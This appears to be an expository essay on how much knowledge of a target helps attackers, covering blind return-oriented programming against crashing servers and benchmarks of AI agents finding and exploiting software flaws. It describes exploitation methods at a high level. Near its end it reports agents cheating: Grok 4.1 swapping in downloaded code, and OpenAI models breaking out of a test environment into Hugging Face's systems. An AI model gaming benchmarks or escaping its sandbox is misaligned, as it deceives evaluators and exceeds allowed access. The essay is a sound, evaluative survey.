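If the memory layout changes after every crash, an attacker on 64-bit Linux needs about 268 million tries on average to guess the position alone, twice as many as if the layout stayed the same. The attacker also has to guess anything else they don't know correctly in the same try.

The attempts also have to reach the same machine. The attack can fail on large sites because they often spread visitors over many servers, each with its own random layout. The method did not work on Windows, which had no equivalent way of copying a running process.

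### How often real services met the conditions

In *Evaluating the Generality and Limits of Blind Return-Oriented Programming Attacks*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Keener (2015) examined 16 network services for these conditions. About half restarted without reshuffling their memory. Three quarters of the ready-made programs contained the pieces of code that the main version of the attack needs. Since an attacker needs both, Keener concluded that most of the services did not appear vulnerable.

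Bittau and colleagues had also described a fallback for programs that lack some of those pieces. It needs other pieces, and 80% of the ready-made programs lacked at least one of them. Whether a program had them could depend on who compiled it. When Keener built ten versions of the database Redis on each of three Linux systems, all ten were suitable on Fedora, three on CentOS and none on Ubuntu. An attacker without a copy could not know in advance whether the program was suitable.

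The nginx version in the Stanford test was an unusually easy target in one respect, because it gave clearer signs of where its useful parts were than any of the 16 services in Keener's survey. Keener inspected those services but did not attack them, so the survey can't show that a determined attacker would have failed. It does suggest that the Stanford team's three successes were against relatively easy targets.

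### Defences, and how many systems adopted them

Bittau and colleagues mainly recommended choosing new random secrets after every crash and randomly placing every part of the program. They also suggested changing the check value for each user or request. Giving every customer a differently arranged copy would not help if the copy kept its arrangement between crashes, because the attacker would learn that arrangement.

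Another option is to wait before restarting. With a pause of 30 seconds after each crash, an attack of 1,000 requests would take about eight hours. An administrator would probably notice on a busy site, but perhaps not overnight on a small one. The pause also lets anyone who can crash the service keep it offline with little effort. Checks that stop a program from writing outside its reserved memory would remove the flaw itself, but in 2014 they could make software run at half its normal speed.

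Adoption has been uneven. OpenSSH (2024), a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, now by default temporarily refuses connections from addresses that crash its server. The block may last 30 seconds at first and grows with repeated offences. Since the same release, the server always starts the program afresh for each connection, with no option to turn this off. The developers did not present either change as a response to the Stanford work, but together the changes counter two of the conditions that attack relied on. The developers also reported that some Linux distributions had modified the program to switch off the reshuffling, and said they did not understand why.

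The number of possible positions limits how much protection reshuffling gives. That OpenSSH release also fixed a critical flaw that researchers at the security company Qualys had exploited on 32-bit Linux machines with random placement switched on. The attack took an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections in the laboratory. Nobody had demonstrated it on 64-bit machines.

nginx still restarts in the old way. After a security firm, depthfirst, found a serious flaw in it in 2026, Uzair Gadit, the head of another security company, told CPO Magazine that nginx replaces each crashed process with an identical one, which gives attackers unlimited tries. Wright (2026), in *NGINX Rift (CVE-2026-42945) Patches Released*, was more reassuring about the immediate danger. Wright's team at AlmaLinux, a free version of Linux, could crash nginx with a single request on every supported release.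 They did not expect a reliable, general exploit to be easy to produce while random placement was on, as it is by default, though they did not rule one out.

Six months later, AlmaLinux's *NGINX2Root* (2026) reported five more nginx flaws, each of which lets an outsider crash a process and potentially run code. None of this shows that the 2014 method would work on these flaws, but anyone who finds the right input can still crash a popular server, and it still restarts in the same state.

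Crashes are also the attack's main weakness, because they are easy to notice and nginx logs each one. According to Keener, this was the most common criticism of the attack. The Stanford team replied that a fast attacker might finish before anyone reacted, which is plausible for an attack that takes one minute.

Later researchers found a less noticeable way to probe. Processors often carry out instructions before it is clear whether the results will be needed, and discard the results if they are not. *Speculative Probing* (2020) describes how to test guesses in instructions whose results will be discarded, so that wrong guesses cause no crash. According to *BlindSide*, the research group VUSec's page on the attack, the target is the core of the operating system, where a crash would normally bring down the whole machine. The attacker still needs to know a flaw, but a defender who only counts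 crashes would miss the probing.

### What a secret program still buys

Kerckhoffs's rule was that only a cipher's key, not its design, should have to stay secret. In the Stanford experiments, the program corresponds to the design, and its random position and check value correspond to the key. The attacker started without the program or those two values and obtained all three. Bittau and colleagues concluded that an unknown program "can only slow but not prevent" such attacks.

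Their overview of 64-bit Linux supports this more strongly than the three successes do. If a server randomised every part of its program and did so again after each crash, they knew of no general method of attack, even for someone who had a copy. If the server omitted either precaution, they had a method with or without a copy. Whether they had a method therefore depended on how the server used randomisation, and keeping the program secret changed only the amount of work.

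Keeping a program secret could greatly increase the number of requests an attacker needs. If the program sits at a fixed position and has no check value, an attacker with an exact copy could prepare the whole exploit in advance and might succeed quietly with the first request. Under the same conditions, the nginx attack, which works without a copy, would have needed about 1,550 requests, many of which would crash the server. That figure excludes the roughly 850 requests the attack used to defeat protections that such a server lacks.

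Hiding only the source code achieved less. The team wrote a second nginx attack that used knowledge of the source code but not of the compiled program. It took under 1,000 requests on a server without those protections. With a 30-second pause after every request, that is about 8 hours, compared with 13 for an attacker who had not read the code. The extra five hours help only an owner who watches for crashes and responds to them.

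The attacker in these comparisons already knows how to trigger a flaw. Someone who can't read the program may never find one, and this may be the greatest benefit of secrecy. Cal.com, for example, relies partly on it. It is hard to say how much protection this gives, but later trials of AI agents on live services provide more direct evidence than anything the Stanford team measured.

Secrecy also prevents helpful outsiders from reviewing the code, and Bittau and colleagues suspected that this lets simple mistakes survive longer in proprietary software. But flaws can go unnoticed in public code too. According to Wright, the nginx flaw that depthfirst found had been in the public code for roughly 18 years.

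## Experiments that give or withhold information about the target

The attackers in the 2014 demonstration started with a way to crash the server. An attacker who doesn't have one must find a flaw and then exploit it, and can fail at either step. Since 2024, several groups have tested how much a description of the flaw helps by giving an AI agent the same task with and without it.

Most of these experiments use flaws from the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number and a short description. Researchers install the flawed version of the program on an isolated machine and tell an agent to attack it. They call the test a "one-day setting" if the agent receives the flaw's description and a "zero-day setting" if it doesn't. "Zero-day" can mislead here because the flaw is already public, so "informed" and "uninformed" are clearer terms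 for the agents.

### GPT-4 with and without a description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 flaws in open-source websites, programming packages and server tools. Their agent used 91 lines of code to connect a language model to a web browser, a terminal, web search and a file editor. When GPT-4 received descriptions of the flaws, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five tries, and 40% of all its tries succeeded. Nine other models and two widely used vulnerability scanners exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%).

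The uninformed agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. If it had exploited those flaws at the 87% rate achieved with descriptions, it would have succeeded in about 0.33 × 0.87 = 29% of cases, or roughly four of the 15. A description evidently supplies more than the name of the flaw. It often identifies the affected part of the program, and it keeps the agent from using up its effort on the search.

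The uninformed agent usually chose one kind of attack and did not go back to try another. It took 21 steps on average, compared with 24 for the informed agent, although it had more to do. Fang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was reaching the limit on how much text it could process at once.

With only 15 flaws, the true success rates are quite uncertain. If the flaws were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 98% for the informed agent and from under 1% to 32% for the uninformed one. These ranges don't overlap, so the description clearly helped GPT-4, but it may have helped much less than the reported percentages suggest. The sample also wasn't random, because the team could include only open-source flaws that they managed to reproduce. Researchers from the same university later criticised such early tests for covering few flaws and checking only one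 type of attack on each.

Memorization is unlikely to explain the high score, because the informed agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended.

### A team of agents without a description

The group then tried to make up for the missing description by dividing the work among several agents. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent explores a website and plans, a second assigns the work, and six others carry out the attacks. Four of the six each specialise in one kind of flaw. The paper first circulated in 2024, and its main results also come from GPT-4.

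On 14 web flaws, all published after the model's training data ended, the uninformed team succeeded 42% of the time when given five tries and 18% when given one. With five tries, a single uninformed agent succeeded roughly 21% of the time, about half the team's rate, while a single informed agent succeeded roughly 76% of the time, about 1.8 times the team's rate. Organising agents into a team therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing description.

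Each specialist also had five or six documents of general knowledge about its kind of flaw. When Zhu and colleagues took these documents away, the success rate per try fell by more than half, while the success rate within five tries fell by about a fifth.

The agents sometimes failed because they had no good way to infer a fact they needed. The team never found one flaw in a ticketing system because it was reachable only at an address that appeared neither on the website nor in its public documentation. In the thought experiments, intelligence is a poor substitute for observing arbitrary details like this address.

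The team also had some information, because the researchers adapted the instructions to each flaw and supplied necessary details such as a user account. An outsider might be able to register for an account on many sites, but would first have to steal one on others.

The team cost an average of $4.39 per attempt and $24.40 per success. The agent in the 2024 study, which was given the description, cost $8.80 per success. Success without the description was therefore about 2.8 times as expensive, though the comparison is rough because the agents and flaws were different. A criminal who can choose among many websites might accept the higher cost.

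### Forty flaws in web applications

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test designed to separate the two settings. It uses 40 critical flaws, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, in free, open-source web applications. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site unresponsive. Every agent gets the site's address and these goals, and informed agents also get the public description of the flaw. Agents may not guess passwords by brute force.

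The best result with GPT-4o was 13% for uninformed agents and 25% for informed ones, in five tries of up to 30 steps each. The paper's results and conclusion both give these figures, but its introduction assigns the 13% to the informed setting. Running the whole benchmark cost less than $100.

One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it had sometimes discovered an easier flaw than the one in the catalogue. In a payroll program, for instance, it got in through the login form, while the catalogue described a flaw on another page. An attacker given a description can spend its effort on a difficult flaw when the target also has an easy one. The target's owner therefore can't work out the risk from the known flaw alone.

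*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the same 40 flaws but gave the informed agent more information: the application's source code, the type of flaw, and the file and lines where it was. The agent did not receive the public description or any existing exploit. With GPT-4o, the informed agent succeeded on the first try for 25% of the flaws, compared with 7.5% for a version that could access the application only from outside. Within five tries, the rates were 30% and 10%.

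The informed system exploited 12 of the 40 flaws, including all four that the uninformed system exploited. If the information made no difference, either system would have been equally likely to be the one that exploited each of the other eight, and the chance of the informed system exploiting all eight would be about 1 in 256. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 40 flaws.

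The organisation of the agents also mattered, as a single agent with the same information reached only 17.5% in five tries. Knowing the exact lines often wasn't enough. Sajadi and colleagues examined 25 of the informed system's failures, many of which had several causes. The system misunderstood what the flaw allowed in 60% of them, attacked the wrong part of the site in 44%, and missed a precondition, such as logging in first, in 44%. The researchers had worked out the locations by hand from repairs, public notices and exploits, so the information was probably more accurate than an attacker would usually have.

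Further tries helped little in either setting. Over five tries, the uninformed system's success rate rose from 7.5% to 10%, and the informed system's rose from 25% to 30%. If each try had succeeded independently at the first-try rate, the uninformed system would have reached 1 − 0.925⁵ = 32% and the informed system 76%. The agents mostly failed on the same flaws each time, so repetition was a weak substitute for knowledge of the target.

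Newer models have beaten all of these scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 90% on CVE-Bench and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87%, both without a description or source code. These are first-try success rates, averaged over three runs. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks because the others had technical problems, and its experts consider the vulnerabilities relatively straightforward.

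So an uninformed model in February 2026 did three times as well as the older GPT-4o had done in five tries with the source code and the flaw's location. GPT-4o could not have learned about these flaws during training, because its data ended in October 2023. By early 2026 the flaws had been public for more than a year and a half, so the newer model's training data may well have included them, and part of the 90% could come from recall. The benchmark versions also differ. OpenAI used version 1.0, while *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of agents that modify themselves, uses version 2.1, so their scores may not be comparable.

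### Information by degrees

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) varies in several steps how much agents are told. It is based on bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay to people who report flaws. Menders, one of the team, explains in a separate project report that the tasks range from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting a particular one. Agents did better the more they were told, and scored between 32.5% and 67.5% when they had to exploit a specific flaw. Tasks that gave more information also separated strong agents from weak ones better, presumably because nearly all agents did badly when they knew little.

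*CyberGym* (2025) is much bigger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects, and researchers can vary how much the agent is told. In the main task, the agent gets a written description of the flaw and the program's source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. This is easier than writing a full exploit, because triggering a flaw may only crash the program. The best agents succeeded on about 20% of the flaws in 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, had reached 85.6% and Claude Mythos 5 had reached 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

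*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) gives the agent some information about the target, but only the type of flaw and which source files to review. As with AutoGPT and the payroll program, the vague hint left the agents free to find another way in, and some found a flaw other than the intended one. Two of these flaws were zero-days in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Chrome's reward programme paid $20,000 for one of them.

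The widest gap appears in *ZeroDayBench*, which tests whether GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 can find and fix 22 new critical flaws in open-source programs. The agents have the code but cannot have read about the flaws. Papernotes' summary of the study puts success at about 12% with the least information and 96% with the most. Repairing a flaw differs from exploiting it, but both require the agent to find it first.

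The comparisons below are those that report success both with and without information about the target. The attack rates are for five tries, and the two for the 14 web flaws come from the ratios in the paper.

| Test | Model | Least information | Most information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 open-source flaws, one agent | GPT-4 | 7% | 87%, with a public description |
| 14 web flaws, one agent | GPT-4 | about 21% | about 76%, with a public description |
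| CVE-Bench, best agent in each setting | GPT-4o | 13% | 25%, with a public description |
| CVE-Bench, the AXE system | GPT-4o | 10% | 30%, with source code and the flaw's type and location |
| ZeroDayBench, finding and repairing | Three models of late 2025 | about 12% | 96%, with full information |

More information led to more success in every row, but how much it helped varied widely. The same kind of description made GPT-4 twelve times as successful on one set of flaws but less than four times as successful on another. No single number can measure the benefit of knowing about a target, because it depends on how hard the flaw is to find and how hard it is to exploit once found.

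### When the attacker already has the flaw

Two benchmarks give the agent a known flaw and test only whether it can use that flaw to take control of the program. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The researchers can switch the usual defences on or off.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, objected that earlier tests counted a crash as a success. They grade exploitation in steps, from running the faulty line of code to taking full control. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the test uses 41 flaws in V8, all reported in 2024 or later and since fixed, in versions of V8 with its normal defences on. Anthropic ran its Claude models on the test, giving each up to 300 turns per run and three runs in each of two variants, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

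OpenAI's newer models have improved quickly on ExploitBench. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% when tested without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI worried that the model might already know the 41 flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra took control in 39.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 11.5%. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

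Familiarity may not explain all of the drop from 100% to 39%. The newer flaws may be harder, and the two percentages may differ in how they include partial progress. In Chen and colleagues' test, disguising familiar projects lowered the models' scores by no more than about 14 percentage points. Still, a perfect score on old flaws is clearly a poor predictor of how a model will do on recent ones.

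CatastropheBench uses software in which nobody knows of a suitable flaw. Valentine (2026), in *Introducing CatastropheBench*, describes it as a tripwire on which scores should stay at zero. ZeroPath, the security company behind it, says each batch has the latest versions of six or seven programs that are critical to the internet. The agent gets the current source code but no hints or internet access, and must produce an exploit that runs its own code on a fresh copy of the target. In July 2026 every model the company had tested scored zero.

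These scores can be set beside the earlier ones:

| Test | What the agent gets | Earlier score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | A running website | 13%, GPT-4o | 90%, GPT-5.3-Codex |
| CyberGym | A description and the source code | about 20%, best in 2025 | 85.6%, GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| SEC-bench Pro | The type of flaw and the relevant files | 63.1%, GPT-5.5 | 85.4%, GPT-6 Astra |
| ExploitGym | A known flaw | 25.95%, GPT-5.5 | 42.4%, GPT-6 Astra |
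| ExploitBench | A known flaw in V8 | 78.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100%, GPT-6 Astra |
| ExploitBench, flaws of summer 2026 | A known flaw in V8 | 11.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.0%, GPT-6 Astra |
| CatastropheBench | Current source code, no known flaw | none | 0%, models of July 2026 |

Across different tests, AIs with more information about the target do not consistently do better. GPT-5.3-Codex did better against web applications it could see only from outside than the stronger Astra did on ExploitGym, where Astra was given the flaw. Browsers and operating-system kernels have layers of defences that most small web applications lack. For a strong attacker, how well the target is built can matter more than whether the attacker has seen it.

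CatastropheBench fits this pattern. Its agents have the full source code of their targets, but none had succeeded by July. However, the targets are some of the most closely examined programs in the world, and Claude Mythos Preview had by then found and exploited previously unknown flaws in other software. This result also predates GPT-6 Astra.

### How the designs affect the measured gap

Memorised flaws make the gap between informed and uninformed attackers look smaller than it is, because an uninformed agent that remembers a flaw's description is effectively informed, while an informed agent gains little from remembering it. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing on flaws published after the model was trained, as the 14-flaw study did, or by using an older model, as Sajadi and colleagues did. However, new models soon appear that were trained after those flaws were published, and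 results from an older model are little guide to current ones.

Limits on time and steps, by contrast, can make an uninformed agent look less capable than it is. It has to search as well as attack, so the same 30-step limit is tighter for it than for an agent that can start on the exploit at once. A real attacker with more money or patience might get much further. But repeated tries helped little in the AXE study, which suggests that extra time helps only if the agent uses it to try something different.

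Small samples limit all of these experiments. In a test with 20 flaws, each flaw accounts for five percentage points of the success rate. The flaws within a test are also often alike, because researchers select ones that are easy to install and check. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench come from one component of one browser, so they reveal less about software in general than 41 unrelated flaws would.

The most important limitation for an owner is that most of the targets are known to be breakable. A simple way to write the chance of a successful attack is

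P(success) = P(usable flaw exists) × P(agent finds it) × P(agent exploits it),

where each later chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Apart from CatastropheBench, these tests set the first factor to one by choosing programs with a confirmed flaw. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one website in 50 has a flaw as easy as those in CVE-Bench. An agent that exploits 90% of such flaws would then get into only 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of websites.

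Nearly all the targets are also open-source, because researchers can't easily rebuild an old version of a company's private software. An agent may therefore remember the targets' code from training. The tests show what happens when an attacker can't look at the code during the attack, but not how an agent would fare against an application whose code has never been public, which is the case that matters to a company like Cal.com in the long run.

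Agents also sometimes cheat, so someone has to read what they did before trusting a high score. In ZeroDayBench, Grok 4.1 replaced the code it was supposed to repair with a downloaded copy in 5.7% of its runs, according to Papernotes. *CatastropheBench* (Lunetta, Karger and Valentine, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark.

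### Do better models need less information?

No published study has measured whether the gap narrows as models improve, and existing results allow only indirect comparisons. To measure it directly, researchers would have to run several generations of models on the same fresh flaws, with and without information, and give the uninformed agents enough time to search.

On CVE-Bench, the gap between informed and uninformed runs seems to be closing. The description raised GPT-4o's score by 12 percentage points, and the source code and location raised it by 20. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% uninformed, so information could add at most ten points on those tasks. However, OpenAI did not publish an informed run. Any gap also disappears once a test becomes easy enough for everyone to pass, so the gap could still be wide on harder flaws.

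The models tested in ZeroDayBench passed only 12% to 14% of the tasks when given the least information, even though they had the source code. More information raised success to 96%. One of these models, GPT-5.2, belongs to the same generation as GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 87% on CVE-Bench without a description of the flaw. Two differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap. The flaws in ZeroDayBench were new, and an agent had to repair the specific flaw the researchers had in mind, while CVE-Bench accepted any way of breaking in. Nobody has determined how much each difference matters. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 12% to 14% figure is probably out of date.

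OpenAI's exercises on simulated networks show in more detail how the change may happen. In one, the agent must break into a server that runs a modified program. Earlier models succeeded only when the testers told them the memory addresses the exploit needed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without that help in at least one of 16 tries. It noticed that the program was unusual, found a copy elsewhere on the network, reverse-engineered it and worked out the exploit. OpenAI built another exercise around a flaw published in 2025 and expected agents to look it up, but the model found the flaw by probing the service directly.

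Neither exercise had active defenders, so the two provide little evidence of how often this would work. In the first, the attack required as much knowledge of the target as before, but the newer model collected that knowledge itself, which it could do because a copy of the program was available.

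## What AI does with source code, compiled programs and patches in hand

An attacker who has a copy of a program can try and fail in private as many times as needed. Several groups measured in 2026 how far AI models get under these conditions, and their results show what an attacker loses without a copy.

### Searching source code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for vulnerabilities in software. They put a program and its source code on a computer without internet access and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code for possible flaws and ran the program to test them, repeating these steps as needed. It then either reported a flaw with a demonstration or concluded that there was none. The researchers gave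 each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a system that searches in much the same way. Its rule is to guess from the code and then check by running it. The system's user is the programmer who added faulty code to the operating system OpenBSD in 1998. Mythos Preview found that fault 27 years later.

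Most runs achieved little. In one test, Carlini and colleagues ran the model once on each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects. It caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and a handful of more serious ones, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs, or about one for every 700 runs. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, caused fewer than half as many crashes and took over no programs. Many of the starting points probably contained no flaw that would allow a takeover, so the one-in-700 rate understates the model's skill. But someone searching this way still has to pay for all 7,000 runs.

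About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was the 1998 fault, which lets an outsider crash a machine. A crash can do a lot of damage but doesn't give the attacker access. The run that found the fault cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

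A rough calculation shows the role of luck. Suppose that each run independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that fault. A thousand runs would then find it with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 runs and cost up to $60,000, which is still cheap for a government or a successful criminal group.

The best-known figure from the assessment comes from a test of whether models could exploit flaws that had already been found. Opus 4.6 had discovered several in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. In several hundred attempts to turn these flaws into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment and gained partial control 29 more times. The 181 are successful attempts, so many of them may use the same flaw.

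The exploits also fall short of taking over a visitor's computer. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a page can do even after it has taken over part of the browser. Anthropic acknowledged that this barrier would have stopped the original experiment's exploits. But Mythos Preview can sometimes get past such barriers. In another test, it combined four browser flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

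### Breaking in from outside

The most complete remote attack was on FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview spent several hours scanning hundreds of files, found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit for it, with no human help after the initial request. The exploit lets anyone on the internet take full control of a FreeBSD machine that runs a certain file-sharing service. The usual defences happened not to cover that part of the code.

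Even with the source code, the model lacked a value that differs from one server to the next and isn't in any copy of the program. Trying every possibility could have taken about 4.3 billion guesses. But by reading the code, the model worked out that servers with a certain extra feature give outsiders enough information to leave only a few guesses.

On Linux, the model found many flaws that an outsider could trigger, but even after several thousand scans it failed to exploit any of them, because the Linux kernel, the core of the system, has several layers of defence. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that combine two to four flaws to give an ordinary user of a machine full control of it. The model had the complete source code of both systems, so what it knew about the target doesn't explain why it broke into one from outside and not the other.

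### False alarms

In Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie objected that Anthropic had not published how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Without that figure, they argued, nobody can tell whether the published successes are typical. They pointed to independent tests in which models that caught nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. They added that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models, although a flaw is easier to find once someone else has announced it.

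Running the program answers much of the objection about false alarms. Some tools stop a program as soon as it misuses memory, and a suspected flaw that sets off such a tool is almost certainly real. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 reported with this kind of check were real. The tools can't detect mistakes in a program's logic, such as a way around a login page, so false alarms remain a problem with those mistakes.

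The check also requires a copy of the software, because an outsider can't attach such a tool to somebody else's server. A blind attacker has to judge from the server's replies whether a suspected flaw is real, and many memory errors have no visible effect on a reply.

### Nearly a thousand flaws in Linux

In October 2026, OpenAI searched the Linux kernel on a larger scale with an unreleased model for security work. A single run, which cost $1.2 million, found and exploited 948 different flaws, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Each flaw lets someone who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it, but an outsider would first need another way in.

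*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) explains how the agents divided the work. Some picked out promising parts of the kernel's millions of lines of code, and others read those parts and flagged anything suspicious. A third group tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The last group wrote exploits, tested them against modern defences and drafted repairs.

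Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* gives the number that passed each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced on a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Different flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

About a quarter of the suspicions failed at the first test. Schneier and Lie had asked Anthropic for this kind of figure, although this one comes from another company's model. It also excludes all the code that agents read and dismissed without listing a suspicion.

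Kovacs (2026) reported in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the run cost roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The newer model exploited more than five times as many, at well under half the price per flaw, even though Linux developers had spent another three months fixing the kernel.

OpenAI also examined a sample of 166 of the new exploits and found at least ten techniques that the outside experts it consulted had never seen. Agents that can test their ideas on a copy of the software can evidently add to the general knowledge they started with.

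Repairs took longer. By the end of the ten days of running and analysis, developers had added fixes for 61 of the flaws to the kernel, and people were discussing another 299 in public. Those discussions give attackers information about flaws still present on real machines.

### Programs without source code

Carlini and colleagues also use Mythos Preview on programs when it has only the compiled version. The model first reconstructs plausible source code from the machine instructions. The researchers then give it both the reconstruction and the original program and ask it to look for vulnerabilities. Because the reconstruction is partly guesswork, they tell it to check its ideas against the original.

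The team reports that it used this method to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems and build exploits for them. Some of the flaws would let an attacker crash servers remotely. Others gave the researchers full control of smartphones or desktop computers. The researchers did all of this offline, on their own copies of the software.

The account gives no success rate and names no products, because the makers had not yet fixed any of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of two of their reports, which allow them to prove later that the reports existed in April 2026. Readers cannot tell from the fingerprints how good the reports are.

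In a later study, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, examined flaws that the makers have already fixed but that remain on machines without the update. They chose 21 Windows kernel flaws made public in January and February 2026, after the training data of all the tested models ended.

The models received the compiled program from before and after each fix, an automatic reconstruction of the older version, a comparison of the two versions, and Microsoft's short public notice, but no source code. They also had the names of the program's functions, which Microsoft publishes. They could test their ideas on a virtual machine running the exact vulnerable version of Windows. The researchers had set the machine to crash immediately if an attempt disturbed its memory.

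Each model had three tries at each flaw. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws for about $2,200. It triggered the first after 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours. It then turned eight of them into exploits that give an ordinary user full control, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, triggered 15 but produced no complete exploit, even with its safeguards switched off.

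Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and took full control through one that Microsoft had put in the lowest category. Microsoft bases these ratings on what human researchers can do, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that it may have to revise them.

The same study included 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, for which the models saw the source code changes. Mythos Preview exploited eight of them (44%), compared with eight of the 21 in Windows (38%). The difference between these rates means little because there were so few flaws and the defences differed. Xiao and colleagues consider the Windows task substantially harder, but the model could still exploit flaws there without source code.

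The Windows test shows that a strong model can exploit a flaw without the source code. It doesn't measure how well a model finds new flaws this way, because comparing the two versions already showed where to look. The only evidence on that is the April account, which gives no rates. Keeping the source code secret now seems to offer little protection against the strongest models when a product is widely sold and anyone can get copies and updates. That conclusion is weaker for an obscure program whose maker doesn't publish the names of its functions, because the reconstructed code would contain fewer clues.

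### What a fix gives away

A fix changes the faulty part of a program, so an attacker who compares the versions before and after can see where the flaw was and often what the programmers had overlooked. This knowledge is target-specific, even when it is public, because it concerns particular versions of one product. It helps an attacker in much the same way as the descriptions that made GPT-4 so much more successful in the 2024 experiment, and it is more precise. But it is useful only against targets that have not yet installed the fix.

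Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to be slow and require specialists. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix.

Models need much less time. In the Firefox part of the study, Mythos Preview triggered its first flaw in about 12 minutes, had its first working exploit in just under an hour and finished all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and for these 18 flaws the median delay was 19 days. Windows users get the fix at the same time as attackers do, but many organisations install updates in stages. On the schedule Xiao and colleagues used for comparison, computers don't have to restart to finish the update until the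 eleventh day.

Such attacks no longer require a restricted model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a study by Epoch AI of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The researchers wanted it to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded, using about $1,000 of computing per attack.

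According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model received the Firefox version under attack, a few simple tools and all public information up to that version's release date. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released browser, but gave no further help. Mozilla describes such changes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which ones closed a security hole and choose which flaws to combine. It built working attacks on all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October.

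Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to develop, according to a Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). In addition to what the fixes revealed, the model rediscovered a non-public flaw in each case and used it to escape Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 after Epoch AI reported it. Since all six attacks relied on it, they are weaker evidence about other browsers than six unrelated successes would be.

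A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000, roughly a hundred times the price of one Firefox attack. Access to a program's public changes is therefore not always enough to build a working attack. The Russian report says a better model might succeed.

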